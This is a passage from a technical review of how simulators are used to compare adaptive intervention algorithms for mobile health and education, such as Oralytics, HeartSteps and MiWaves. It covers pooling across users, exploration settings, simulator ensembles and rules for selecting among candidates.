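Here Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x, and φ is the density of Z. The second term follows because the integral of zφ(z) from −x to infinity is φ(x).

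When m = 1, sending messages to everyone gains 1. In a varied population with precise estimates (t² = 4, v = 1), messages harm 31 per cent of users, and personalising gains 1.32. In a population of similar users with noisy estimates (t² = 0.25, v = 9), messages harm only 2 per cent of users, but 37 per cent have a negative estimate. A personalised policy therefore withholds messages from many people who would benefit, and gains only 0.66.

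A team whose simulator shows the varied population will personalise, and if the real users are similar, it will lose a third of the benefit. A team that makes the opposite mistake will pool its users and lose about a quarter of what personalising would have gained. Understating the noise within users, as the first Oralytics model did, makes v too small, which favours personalising. Mistaking noise in the estimated effects for real differences between users also favours personalising, because it makes t² too large.

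For Oralytics, suppose a message adds 6 seconds on average and ten weeks of a user's own data estimate that user's effect with a standard error of 11 seconds. Personalising on these raw estimates then beats sending to everyone only if the true effects have a standard deviation of at least about 9 seconds across users. At 9 seconds, messages would harm a quarter of users. Halfway through the trial, when the estimates are noisier, the threshold is 10.6 seconds. In the earlier example of a randomised trial with 28 people, the data were compatible with any standard deviation from zero to 11 seconds, so they could not show which approach was better.

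A pooled algorithm also has to learn whether m is positive, which the calculation leaves out. This is usually the easier task. Even with the noisy estimates above, the average over 72 users has a standard error of 0.36, so its sign is wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time.

### Partial pooling and its dependence on the variances

Partial pooling moves each user's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. With normal effects and errors, the best estimate of a user's effect is

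b̃ = (t² b̂ + v m)/(t² + v)

In the population of similar users, someone with a raw estimate of −5 gets a shrunken estimate of 0.84 and still receives messages. The algorithm withholds messages only if the raw estimate is below −vm/t², which is −36 for the similar users and −0.25 for the varied ones.

| Rule | Gain with varied users (t² = 4, v = 1) | Gain with similar users (t² = 0.25, v = 9) |
|---|---|---|
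| Send to everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Send if the raw estimate is positive | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Partial pooling with the correct variances | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Partial pooling with the other population's variances | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of each user's effect | 1.40 | 1.00 |

With the correct variances, partial pooling does at least as well as the better of the two simple designs. But if the algorithm's variances come from a simulator of the varied users and it is then used on the similar users, it gains only 0.69, hardly more than with no pooling. For a given average effect, its decisions depend only on the ratio v/t². If only v were wrong, the gain would be 0.96, and if only t² were wrong, it would be 0.88.

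An algorithm can reduce this risk by estimating the variances from the deployment's own data. With 72 similar users, its estimate of t² would be rough, with a standard error of about 1.6 around a true value of 0.25. But even an estimate at the top of the 95 per cent range, 3.3, would reduce the gain by only 9 per cent, provided v was about right.

Partial pooling works because it assumes that users' effects come from a common distribution. In *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without that assumption. They divided a population into cells, each with its own noisy estimate of the treatment effect, and let the number of cells grow while the information per cell stayed limited. They proved that no rule can then guarantee a loss that shrinks towards zero, and that in the worst case no rule does better than following the sign of each raw estimate.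 Likewise, recruiting more users does not help an algorithm that learns about each user separately.

In a simulation by Koch and colleagues with 100 cells and an average effect of zero, following the sign of each cell's raw estimate was wrong in 45 per cent of cells and earned 14 per cent of the best possible value. This roughly agrees with the formula above. With m = 0, a personalised policy earns the share t/s of the best value, so a share of 14 per cent means that the effects vary about a seventh as much as the noise. Averaging over neighbouring cells raised the share to as much as 46 per cent, because the effects in this simulation changed gradually from cell to cell.

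### How much personalising helps on real data

Personalising is justified only if the best action differs between users. Different effects are not enough, because if a message adds 2 seconds for one user and 20 for another, both should receive it.

*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) presents a test that uses historical data to check whether users benefit from a personalised policy. The test learns a personalised policy and the best single action from part of the data, compares the two on another part, and averages the result over many random splits.

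Li and Brunskill found no significant benefit among 647 patients with chronic depression who had received a drug, psychotherapy or both. They also found none among about 200,000 participants in online courses, whom researchers had randomly assigned to different kinds of encouragement to finish. The estimated gain in course completion was 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of 0.26. They call such margins confidence intervals, but in the two examples where they also give a test statistic, the margins are standard errors. If the margin for course completion is also a standard error, a gain of 0.7 points is still plausible, which is not negligible when only about 10 per cent of participants complete a typical course.

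Personalising clearly helped with joke recommendations, raising the average rating by 0.134 on what the paper treats as a five-point scale. The algorithm had each of 48,447 people's ratings of 90 other jokes, which reveal a lot about a person's sense of humour. By contrast, Oralytics has little information about its users beyond the time and their recent brushing.

The result can also depend on how an analyst splits the data. In the depression data, 8 per cent of random splits into two halves, one to learn the policies and the other to compare them, showed a significant benefit from personalising. A team that tried several splits could easily find one of these.

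With enough data, even small differences between users can be useful. In two Netflix experiments, Koch and colleagues grouped users into 100 cells by predicted engagement and length of subscription. The larger experiment tested giving newer titles more weight when training the recommender. Even with about 20 million users, or 200,000 per cell, its raw estimates were very noisy. After smoothing, personalised policies significantly outperformed both applying the change to everyone and applying it to no one in each experiment. The groups that responded better differed between the experiments. Putting more weight on newer titles worked better for highly engaged users with shorter subscriptions, while changing the information used about new releases worked better for less engaged users with longer ones.

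These tests need data on every action under consideration. Li and Brunskill's method could be adapted to a micro-randomised trial, but the Oralytics team could not have learned anything by applying it to ROBAS 2, because that study sent no messages.

### The comparison before the Oralytics trial

Trella and colleagues therefore compared pooling choices in their simulator. Each of their six candidate algorithms used either a linear or a zero-inflated Poisson model of the reward, and learned from one user at a time, from clusters of four users, or from all 72. They call the clustering partial pooling, but it was not shrinkage, because the four users in a cluster shared one policy that used no data from the other clusters.

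In the four environments, users' habits were either stable or changing, and message effects were either shared or specific to each user. The table gives the average reward in seconds over 100 simulated trials, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.6.

| Reward model and pooling | Stable habits, user-specific effects | Changing habits, user-specific effects | Stable habits, shared effects | Changing habits, shared effects |
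|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no pooling | 97.2 | 99.7 | 103.7 | 105.6 |
| Linear, clusters of four | 99.8 | 102.3 | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| Linear, full pooling | 101.3 | 104.0 | 109.0 | 111.2 |
| Poisson, no pooling | 100.0 | 102.6 | 107.2 | 109.4 |
| Poisson, clusters of four | 100.5 | 103.0 | 108.2 | 110.2 |
| Poisson, full pooling | 100.8 | 103.4 | 108.4 | 110.5 |

The fully pooled linear algorithm performed best in every environment. It beat the unpooled linear version by 4.1 seconds in the environment with stable habits and user-specific effects, a gap of about five standard errors if the runs were independent. It beat the fully pooled Poisson version by only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. Trella and colleagues also preferred the linear model because its updates are simpler and more stable to compute.

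User-specific effects reduced the lead of full pooling over no pooling by just over a second. They were very unlikely to reverse it, because the simulated effects were large and mostly positive, so one policy suited nearly everyone. An environment in which messages discouraged a third of users would have been a harder test of full pooling.

The linear model's prior may also have worsened the unpooled version's results. As printed, the prior puts each effect within about 10 seconds of zero, although Trella and colleagues call it uninformative. The simulated messages added 20 seconds or more on average. After five weeks, one user's data give a standard error of about 16 seconds. If the estimated effect were 20 seconds, Thompson sampling would send messages with a probability of about 0.65 under the printed prior, compared with the maximum of 0.75 under a flat prior. Pooled data from 72 users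 largely override the prior, so a wider one might have narrowed the gap between the two versions.

The team checked whether pooling hurt the worst-off users by looking at the 25th percentile of users' average rewards. In the environment with stable habits and user-specific effects, it was 69.8 seconds with full pooling and 65.6 without. This measure mainly identifies people who brush little, so it would miss someone who brushes well but gets unhelpful messages from the shared policy.

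Trella and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the linear model a fixed noise variance taken from ROBAS 2, the same data used to build the simulated users, and that treating this variance as known is unrealistic. They also suspected that their environments were too similar to reveal differences between the candidates. They expected the no-pooling approach to perform best when users were very different and there was enough data on each, and they planned tests with more variation and less noise. They chose full pooling for the trial and later re-examined that choice using the trial's data.

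### IntelligentPooling

An algorithm can also adjust the degree of pooling as it learns. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) presents such an algorithm, developed for HeartSteps. Like the ADAPT simulator, it models each user's weights as a shared average plus a personal deviation, here called a random effect. The variance of the random effects corresponds to t². The algorithm regularly re-estimates this variance and the noise variance by empirical Bayes, choosing the values that make the rewards so far most probable.

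Tomkins and colleagues illustrate the effect with a formula for two users and a single weight. Suppose the users' own data give estimates of 2 and −1, each with an error variance of 1, and the prior for the shared weight has mean 0 and variance 1. If the random effects have a variance of 0.1, the formula changes the estimates to 0.48 and 0.20, so the algorithm predicts that both users will benefit. If the variance is 10, the estimates become 1.83 and −0.90, and the algorithm predicts that only the first user will benefit.

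The team tested the algorithm on simulated users based on the 41 participants in the first HeartSteps trial. Each simulated trial had 32 users, who joined over several weeks and each stayed for ten, and the team ran 50 trials for each type of population. At each decision, the algorithm chose between suggesting a short walk and sending a brief message about sitting less. Full pooling did very well when all users responded alike but got worse as their responses varied more. Learning separately for each user was so slow that it caught up with full pooling only when responses varied most.

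In another population, half the users did better with the walking suggestion in 75 per cent of situations and the other half in 25 per cent. No algorithm had information about which half a user belonged to.

| Algorithm | Share of walking suggestions, users they usually suit | Share of walking suggestions, users they seldom suit |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| No pooling | 0.65 | 0.49 |
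| Gang of Bandits | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| IntelligentPooling | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Full pooling treated the two halves almost the same. Because the team kept the probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8, the best achievable shares were about 0.63 and 0.28, a difference of 0.35. IntelligentPooling achieved about two thirds of that difference, 0.23.

Tomkins and colleagues report that IntelligentPooling had 26 per cent less regret than the leading alternative, Gang of Bandits, which shares data along a network of similar users. Nobody would know the true network in practice, so the team distorted it by linking dissimilar users at half the strength of similar ones. The size of the advantage therefore depends partly on how much distortion they chose. In the population with the most variation, the simulator also drew individual differences from a normal distribution, as in IntelligentPooling's own model.

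The team then used the algorithm for ten participants in the second HeartSteps trial. Participants could receive a suggestion at only about 23 per cent of decision times, which leaves roughly 100 usable decisions per person in 90 days. When the team fitted all three models to the data afterwards, the unpooled one had hardly moved from its prior. IntelligentPooling had learned more and still estimated a positive effect for some people and a negative one for others. This shows that it can personalise with little data, but not that the differences it estimated between people were real or that acting on them increased walking. Participants took more steps after suggestions than at other times, but that comparison is confounded because the algorithm chose when to send them. Tomkins and colleagues treat the study only as a test of feasibility.

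### reBandit and the MiWaves app

*reBandit* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of model for MiWaves, an app intended to help people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use. The algorithm decides twice a day for 30 days whether to send a message. The reward measures engagement with the app on a scale from 0 to 3. The team could not run the published code for IntelligentPooling, and designed its own procedure for updating the variances without supervision.

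The simulator used data from 42 people in an earlier study, SARA, which had one decision a day for 30 days. The team fitted a separate model to each person, then drew 120 users with replacement for each simulated trial. In some environments it added a positive effect of messages, and in others it made users respond less after many messages. It ran 500 trials in each of 15 environments, comparing reBandit with full pooling and with sending messages at random half the time. It did not test learning separately for each user because it considered 30 days too short. The trials therefore show what personalising adds to full pooling, but not how much reBandit gains from sharing data between users.

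The table shows the average total reward per user, out of a possible 180, in the environments where users do not tire of messages. The 95 per cent margins are below 0.2.

| Effect of messages | reBandit | Full pooling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, as in SARA | 128.54 | 127.78 | 127.83 |
| Low | 129.44 | 129.10 | 128.97 |
| High | 132.25 | 132.21 | 131.05 |

reBandit's lead over full pooling shrank from 0.76 to 0.04 as the added effects grew. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure was responsible. It gave every user a benefit from messages, which made the users more alike and left less to personalise. Making users tire of messages had the same result, because it pushed all the affected users in the same direction. When everyone tired of them quickly and the effects were minimal, both learning algorithms beat random sending by about 9 points but were practically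 level with each other. The team points out that stronger effects might make real users differ more, in which case its simulator understates the value of personalising.

The simulator may also err in the other direction. Each person's model estimates separate message effects for several circumstances from at most 30 days of data, and Ghosh and colleagues say they deliberately overfitted the models to capture the noise. Some differences in how simulated users respond are therefore probably chance patterns in the SARA data. In the simulator these patterns are permanent traits that an algorithm can learn, so they favour reBandit, especially in the environments without added effects, where its lead was largest. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the lead grows as users become more different, but their environments changed the strength of the effects along with their spread. Varying the spread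 while holding the average constant would test that conclusion directly.

The MiWaves algorithm ran in a clinical trial from March to May 2024 (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2024). According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the trial had only one arm, and every participant received the intervention. No group used a fully pooled algorithm, so the trial could not directly show whether partial pooling made a difference.

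## Comparing candidate algorithms on several simulators

Whether pooling helps depends on variances that a small study can't measure precisely, and a simulator contains many other assumptions like this. A team can rely less on any one guess by running every candidate algorithm in several simulators. It can create these simulators by building variants by hand, refitting one model to resampled data, or fitting models of different forms. If the candidates rank differently from one simulator to another, the team needs a rule for combining the scores.

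### Variants that each represent a worry

Trella and colleagues planned the Oralytics comparison with the PCS framework. PCS originally stood for predictability, computability and stability, standards for judging prediction algorithms. A learning algorithm has to choose good actions rather than predict outcomes, so the team replaced predictability with personalisation, meaning that the algorithm should maximise each user's average reward.

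Trella and colleagues suggest measuring personalisation by the average reward and the 25th percentile of users' average rewards, the same two figures they used to compare pooling choices. They also suggest measuring the average reward up to various points in the trial, which shows how fast the algorithm learns.

Computability concerns whether the algorithm can run within the study's limits. For example, the algorithm can't use yesterday's brushing as a state feature if the toothbrush uploads that data after the next decision. A small engineering budget favours a simple algorithm, which is easier to test and monitor. Limits on the action probabilities, like those in Oralytics, are also computability constraints. Every simulated trial should include all these constraints. Otherwise, a candidate can score well by using information or freedom that it won't have in deployment.

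Stability partly means that the software works consistently, because people abandon apps that don't. It also means that the algorithm should perform well in a range of plausible environments. Trella and colleagues recommend starting with a base simulator that mimics the data as closely as possible, then building variants that each model one of the team's concerns. Typical concerns are that users respond differently to the same message, that their responses change over time, and that daily life adds a lot of noise.

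Suppose a team has these three concerns and gives each a mild and a severe version. Covering every combination takes eight simulators, and running six candidate algorithms 100 times on each takes 4,800 simulated trials. Changing one concern at a time takes only four simulators and shows which assumption alters the ranking, but it misses the effects of combinations, some of which matter. For example, differences between users favour personalising much more when noise is low.

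Variants cover only the worries that somebody thought of. None of the four Oralytics variants, for example, had many users who found messages annoying.

### Ensembles that express limited data

Bootstrapping approximates how a fitted simulator would change if different people had taken part in the study. With ROBAS 2, a team would draw 32 users with replacement from the original 32, refit the simulator to them, and repeat. The result would be a simulator ensemble, a set of simulators that are all plausible given the same limited data.

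Guo and colleagues recommend running each candidate algorithm in every simulator in the ensemble and choosing the one with the highest average score. They call this uncertainty-aware selection, as opposed to plug-in selection, which uses a single fitted simulator. Choosing by replay is also plug-in selection by their definition, because the log serves as the only simulator.

### Why exploring too little costs more than exploring too much

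The theory of Guo and colleagues concerns candidates that differ only in how much they explore. One of the algorithms they study is UCB (upper confidence bound). At decision t, it adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is

√(2h ln t / N)

where N is how often the algorithm has taken that action and h is the exploration setting. Suppose there are two actions, their true averages differ by d, and their rewards have variance s². A rough calculation shows what different values of h cost over a long deployment of T decisions.

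The algorithm keeps trying the worse action until that action's bonus falls below d, which takes about 2h ln T / d² tries. Each try loses d, so exploration loses about 2h ln T / d in total. This loss grows only in proportion to h.

Exploring too little can be far more expensive. Suppose the better action's first reward is so low that the action looks worse for the rest of the deployment, even with its bonus. The reward then has to fall short by at least √(2h ln T). Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is roughly

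exp(−2h ln T / 2s²) = T^(−h/s²)

In that case the algorithm loses d at nearly all T decisions, so this rare event adds about dT^(1−h/s²) to the expected regret. The logarithmic regret from exploration dominates if h is at least s², and the regret from getting stuck dominates if h is smaller.

Guo and colleagues prove that these growth rates hold for UCB and for Thompson sampling, where h is the reward variance that the algorithm assumes.

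Suppose the simulator has a variance of 4 but the real variance is 9. In a long simulated run, h = 4 has the lowest regret, because it is the lowest setting with logarithmic regret and higher settings only add to it. In deployment, the regret with h = 4 grows like T^(1−4/9), or T^0.56, so it increases by a factor of about 3.6 when the number of decisions increases tenfold. With h = 9, going from 1,000 to 10,000 decisions would increase the regret by only a third. The opposite mistake, using h = 9 when the real variance is 4, makes the regret 2.25 times as large as it would be with h = 4 in the long run, but it still grows only logarithmically.

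These are growth rates, and they omit constants that matter in short trials. With d = 1 and h = 9, the formula 2h ln T / d gives a regret of 89 over 140 decisions, while flipping a coin every time would give a regret of only 70.

A team that copies the noise variance from its simulator into its algorithm sets h directly. The Oralytics team did this with ROBAS 2, but Oralytics also limits the action probabilities, which prevents the worst outcome.

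### How averaging changes the choice

A setting that explores too little for some simulators in the ensemble does very badly on them, while one that explores too much does slightly worse on all of them. The large losses weigh heavily in an average, so averaging across the ensemble favours more exploration than testing on a single simulator does.

In the proof, the ensemble varies only the two actions' average rewards and keeps their estimated variances fixed. This is enough because the risk of getting stuck depends on the variance of whichever action is better. Suppose the estimated variance is 4 for the action that looks better and 10 for the other, while both true variances are 9. On a single simulator, h = 4 performs best. But in some members of the ensemble the other action is better, and h = 4 does badly there. An h of about 10 therefore performs best on average, and this choice keeps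 the real regret logarithmic.

Guo and colleagues prove that in a long enough deployment, averaging never leads to less exploration than using a single simulator. They also show that with plenty of earlier data, averaging turns polynomial growth into logarithmic growth with a probability of at least about a quarter. This fits the example, where the estimated variance is too low for the better action half the time and, independently, too high for the other action half the time.

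In the proof, the deployment grows infinitely long while the earlier data stay the same, so even a very unlikely member of the ensemble eventually dominates the average. That would not happen in a ten-week trial.

The team therefore also ran simulations with a limited number of decisions. The actions' averages differed by 1, the rewards had a standard deviation of 3, and 25 earlier records were available to guide a deployment of 5,000 decisions. If 25 records divide about evenly between the actions, the worse action has the higher sample average 20 per cent of the time, and the estimated variance falls between 4.6 and 14.9 in 95 per cent of cases. The ensemble varied both the averages and the variance in these simulations.

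Averaging over several simulators reduced the mean regret for both algorithms. It also cut the variance of the regret across repetitions from 1,137 to 573 for UCB and from 869 to 363 for Thompson sampling. Settings that explored too little still caused 51 per cent of the regret with the ensemble, down from 61 per cent with a single simulator.

### Candidates that depend on a lucky guess

Averaging can help with other choices too. Guo and colleagues show that if a simulator has one uncertain parameter x, and a candidate's score J changes smoothly with it, then the average over the ensemble is approximately

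J(x̂) + ½ J″(x̂) v

Here x̂ is the fitted value, v is the variance of x across the ensemble, and J″ is the curvature of the score. Negative curvature means the candidate loses more when x moves one way than it gains when x moves equally far the other way.

For example, candidate A scores 100 in the fitted simulator, 80 if users are a little less responsive, and 106 if they are a little more responsive. Candidate B scores 98, 95 and 101. A scores higher in the fitted simulator, but B has the higher average across the two altered simulators, 98 to 93. If all scores changed linearly with responsiveness, as B's do, averaging would not change the ranking and the ensemble would be unnecessary.

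To test this beyond simple bandits, the team used two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The candidates were learning algorithms that put different weights on staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. The "real" robot was heavier and more slippery than the standard model and had stiffer joints. The team estimated these properties from noisy records of random movements. The ensemble had 12 members, and both selection rules used 12 training runs per candidate. The table shows the average success of the chosen candidate on the "real" robot over 300 repetitions.

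| Earlier episodes | Hopper, single simulator | Hopper, ensemble | Walker2d, single simulator | Walker2d, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.585 | 0.594 |
| 80 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.594 | 0.616 |
| 320 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| Best candidate | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The ensemble did better in all six comparisons, significantly in three. On Hopper with 20 episodes, it reduced the shortfall relative to the best candidate by about 40 per cent. It helped most with bad outcomes, raising the 10th percentile of success from 0.764 to 0.930.

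The Walker2d results fit the theory less well. Sixteen times as much data hardly improved the single simulator's choices, so too little data probably wasn't the main reason they fell short. The ensemble's advantage should also have shrunk as its members became more alike, but the measured advantage was 0.009 with 20 episodes and 0.020 with 320. The statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true advantage may have shrunk. Noise in the training runs could also have affected both rules.

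### What the members of an ensemble have in common

Guo and colleagues assume no shift between the earlier data and deployment, so their ensemble represents only the uncertainty from limited data. They leave combining ensembles with methods for distribution shift to future work.

Bootstrapping also gives every simulator in the ensemble the same form of model. If the Oralytics team had bootstrapped its first simulator, every copy would have used a Poisson distribution and understated the variance of brushing sessions. Resampling also wouldn't have added any data on messages. An ensemble can make a team more confident in a choice that depends on a mistake all its simulators share.

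Models of the same form can still disagree more than their accuracy suggests. *EVOL* (2026) describes a method for recommending what a student should practise next. Policies were trained in one simulator, a neural network that predicts students' answers, and then tested in four more networks with the same design, trained on different subsets of the data from different random starting points. All five networks ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about 70 per cent of the time. But the new networks' estimates of how well each student had mastered each concept had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the original's. Policies from every method did worse in the new simulators. The policies were fixed, so the test shows how much they had adapted to one simulator, but not how well a learning algorithm would recover in another.

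### Simulators with different model forms

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposed testing each teaching policy on several models of how students learn. The matrix has a row for each student model and a column for each policy, and each cell holds the simulated score. If a policy scores best in only one row, especially the row for the model used to design it, its high score may come from that model's mistakes.

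The idea came out of a failed experiment with a program that teaches fractions to children aged about nine to eleven. The team fitted a model called G-SCOPE to data from earlier students and used it to design policies that adapt the order of activities to each student. A baseline policy cycled through the three main topics in a fixed order. Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* gives the simulated and real scores on the final test, out of 16.

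| Students | Adaptive policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.9 ± 2.6 | 5.5 ± 2.6 |
| Simulated, G-SCOPE (used to design the policy) | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
| Simulated, Bayesian knowledge tracing | 7.0 ± 1.0 | 6.5 ± 0.8 |
| Simulated, deep knowledge tracing | 8.6 ± 2.1 | 9.9 ± 1.5 |

In the G-SCOPE simulator, the adaptive policy raised the average score by 3.2 points. Real students scored 0.6 points lower with it than with the baseline, and the difference was not significant.

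Results from the other two models would have been a warning. Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned each skill and sometimes guesses or slips. Under that model, the gain was only half a point. Under deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to predict answers from a student's history, the baseline did better. The margins for real students are probably standard deviations. If the margins for simulated students are too, the G-SCOPE students varied about a third as much as the real ones, much like the simulated users in the first Oralytics model.

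The team ran these extra simulations after the experiment, so the results show only that the matrix could have caught the mistake. A second experiment tested predictions made with the matrix in advance. The new policy gave students the quickest activities first and skipped activities when students seemed to have mastered the skills involved. Most of the student models predicted an improvement of at least one point over the baseline, and the predictions ranged from 0.31 to 2.23 points. In a trial with 220 students, the baseline group averaged 8.12 and the new policy group averaged 7.97. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from −0.9 to 0.6, which rules out most of the predictions but not the smallest.

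According to Doroudi, the models did not adequately account for differences between the new students and the earlier ones, and the team misjudged how long activities would take. Although the models represented learning differently, they all drew these times from earlier records, regardless of the order of activities. Some activities had been quick in the past because students had reached them after a lot of practice. When the new policy put these activities first, students took much longer to complete them.

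The matrix has a better record in simpler tasks. Doroudi notes that several teaching policies that beat their baselines with real students had first gone through robust checks or importance sampling. But many of these successes came from tasks such as learning word pairs, for which psychologists already have good models, so the checks may not explain them.

If the policy is fixed and the log suits the method, a team can reweight the log to add a row that doesn't rely on a student model. In one example from *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a model based on student ability and question difficulty scored a new policy at 0.787. The existing policy scored 0.641. Reweighting put the new policy at 0.537, below the existing one. The model had apparently predicted benefits from harder questions that the logged answers didn't support.

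Researchers who train chatbot tutors on simulated students have begun to make similar checks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained against one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only there. *PEARL* (2026) tested its trained tutor with three student simulators and found gains of 11.0 to 14.9 points with all of them, so the gain doesn't depend on a single simulator. However, the points measure the quality of the tutoring in simulated conversations, not how much real students would learn.

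### Choosing by average, worst case or lower quartile

Suppose a team compares three candidate algorithms on three simulators. The figures are invented and give seconds of brushing per window. The last column shows the 25th percentile of users' averages, averaged over the simulators.

| Candidate | Similar users | Varied users | Users who tire of messages | Average | Worst case | Lower quartile of users |
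|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 104 | 89 | 101.0 | 89 | 66 |
| B | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98.0 | 95 | 69 |
| C | 105 | 100 | 93 | 99.3 | 93 | 72 |

Algorithm A wins on average, B in the worst case, and C for the lower quartile of users. The average and the worst case summarize results across simulators, whereas the lower quartile summarizes results across users within each simulator. A team can therefore calculate the lower quartile in each simulator, then take the average or the worst of those values.

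Choosing by average accepts a bad result in one simulator in return for better results in the others. This makes sense if the weights reflect how likely each simulator is. Bootstrapping supplies such weights, at least for the uncertainty from limited data. Hand-built variants come without them, and weighting the variants equally gives more influence to the concerns for which the team built more variants. In the example, if the first two simulators are equally likely, A has the best average when the probability that users tire of messages is below 53 per cent. The team may be able to agree that the probability is below this threshold even if it can't agree on an exact figure.

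Choosing by worst case protects against the simulator with the lowest score, however improbable it is, so one far-fetched simulator can decide the result. B scores 6 seconds higher than A if users tire of messages, but 10 lower if users are similar and 5 lower if they are varied. The worst case may also be a population that brushes little under any algorithm, where the choice hardly matters. It can help instead to compare each candidate with the best one in the same simulator. The largest shortfall is then 6 seconds for A, 10 for B and 5 for C, so this version of the rule selects C.

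Choosing by the lower quartile of users protects people with low rewards, but the average user loses 1.7 seconds if the team picks C over A. The team can still miss serious harm to a tenth of users, because the 25th percentile need not change when the people below it do worse. The 25th percentile is also noisier than the mean, and if users' averages follow a normal distribution, estimating it with the same precision takes almost twice as many simulated users.

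For a first deployment, it seems reasonable to choose the candidate with the best average score across simulators, reject any that does unacceptably badly in a plausible simulator, and check the lower quartile separately. Guo and colleagues found that using a plain average reduced regret without optimising for the worst case. The team should settle the rule before it sees the scores, since choosing a rule afterwards to favour a preferred candidate would add to the optimiser's curse.

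### Uncertainty penalties and domain randomisation

Other branches of reinforcement learning used sets of simulators earlier, mainly to train a single policy. Around 2020, researchers began to train policies on old data with a penalty for uncertain predictions, an approach known as pessimism. The simulated reward for taking action a in state s becomes

r̂(s, a) − c · u(s, a)

where u measures how much the models in an ensemble disagree and c sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then avoids situations in which a high predicted reward may just be a mistake.

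Such ensembles are now standard in model-based reinforcement learning, according to Guo and colleagues. The penalty suits a policy that has to work without further learning. It is less suitable for scoring learning algorithms, because they learn which actions work by trying uncertain ones, and the penalty lowers their scores for doing so.

Domain randomisation became popular in robotics from about 2017. Designers vary properties of the simulator, such as mass and friction, during training so that the policy can't rely on exact values. Later versions use real data to choose the ranges for these properties. The method is still used to cope with differences between the simulator and reality, which bootstrapping alone doesn't address. But it prepares the policy only for variations that the designers include, and very wide ranges can make the policy too cautious under ordinary conditions. For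 a team choosing a learning algorithm, the nearest equivalent is a set of hand-built simulator variants with randomly drawn settings, such as a different average message effect in each simulated trial.

### Keeping simulated trials as restricted as real ones

Running several simulators doesn't help if the algorithm can do things in all of them that it can't do in deployment. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, separate two purposes that researchers often confuse. Researchers who want the best possible Go player or the best controller for a simulated plant can use every advantage the software offers, but those who use the simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment have to give up the advantages that deployment lacks.

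The learner should therefore have only one copy of the environment, and should not be able to return to a chosen state or see several outcomes of the same action. In Oralytics, for example, it can't go back to Tuesday evening to find out how Ben would have brushed without the message. Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of PQN, an algorithm that learned well from 128 parallel copies of a small arcade game but lost that advantage with only one.

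Vandergrift and colleagues treat all the users of a recommender system as one environment. By the same logic, a simulated trial with 72 users is one environment, not 72 copies of one. The designers can run hundreds of trials to estimate an algorithm's score, but the algorithm must not carry anything it has learned from one trial into the next. It must also have the same settings in every simulator, because the designers can't retune it for the real population before they have any data from it.

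The score should cover the rewards users receive while the algorithm learns. A common alternative is to report only the value of the best policy the algorithm finds. Vandergrift and colleagues show a learning curve that rises and then deteriorates. The best policy from that run looks excellent, but users in a deployment would have experienced the decline. Vandergrift and colleagues allow exceptions where early mistakes do no harm, such as when an engineer is still setting up a factory robot, but in a health trial the first weeks matter as much to participants as the last.

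In their robot experiments, Guo and colleagues scored each policy after 300,000 steps of training and did not count how the robot performed along the way. These results therefore suggest that an ensemble can help to choose an algorithm that ends up with a good policy. The evidence for lower regret during learning comes from their bandit simulations, which had two actions.

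## Adapting a simulator to new users and changed conditions

Resampling old data changes the mix of participants but adds no new kinds of people. An ensemble built from the HeartSteps participants in Seattle would contain only the routines of cardiac patients there, but the next HeartSteps trial enrolled sedentary adults in Southern California. Xu and colleagues developed a simulator that a team can adjust to a new population before its trial starts. They tested it by replaying the HeartSteps trials in order, treating each one as if it had not yet happened.

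### From Seattle to Southern California

| | Versions 2 and 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Seattle | Southern California |
| Participants | Cardiac patients | Overweight, sedentary adults |
| Dates | January 2019 to March 2021 | June 2020 to October 2022 |
| People in the data | 113 | 72 |
| Busiest times of day | 12 to 3 pm | 6 to 9 am and 3 to 6 pm |
| Mean steps per hour | 329 | 350 |
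| Median steps per hour | 21 | 129 |
| Hours without steps | 42% | 12% |

People walked about as much in both places, but at different times. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two peaks reflect hybrid work after the start of the pandemic. But version 3 also ran through the first year of the pandemic, so the participants' age, health or location may explain as much of the difference. The team also suspects that people in version 4 wore their trackers mainly while active, which would account for the few empty hours. If so, part of the shift comes from the measurements, and a simulator fitted to the Seattle data would get them wrong even if both groups walked in the same way.

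### Building the simulator in three steps

Xu and colleagues call their simulator a digital twin, a model that its makers keep updating with data from the system it imitates. It represents a population, although medical digital twins usually represent one patient. The simulator is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise added to real records and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Each new record is a week of hourly step counts, generated to fit a short text summary of a person's answers to the baseline survey.

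The team first pre-trained the model on almost 35,000 weeks of activity-tracker data from people who received no suggestions, 1,507 participants in a national US health study called All of Us. This teaches the model what ordinary weeks look like and how they vary with people's circumstances.

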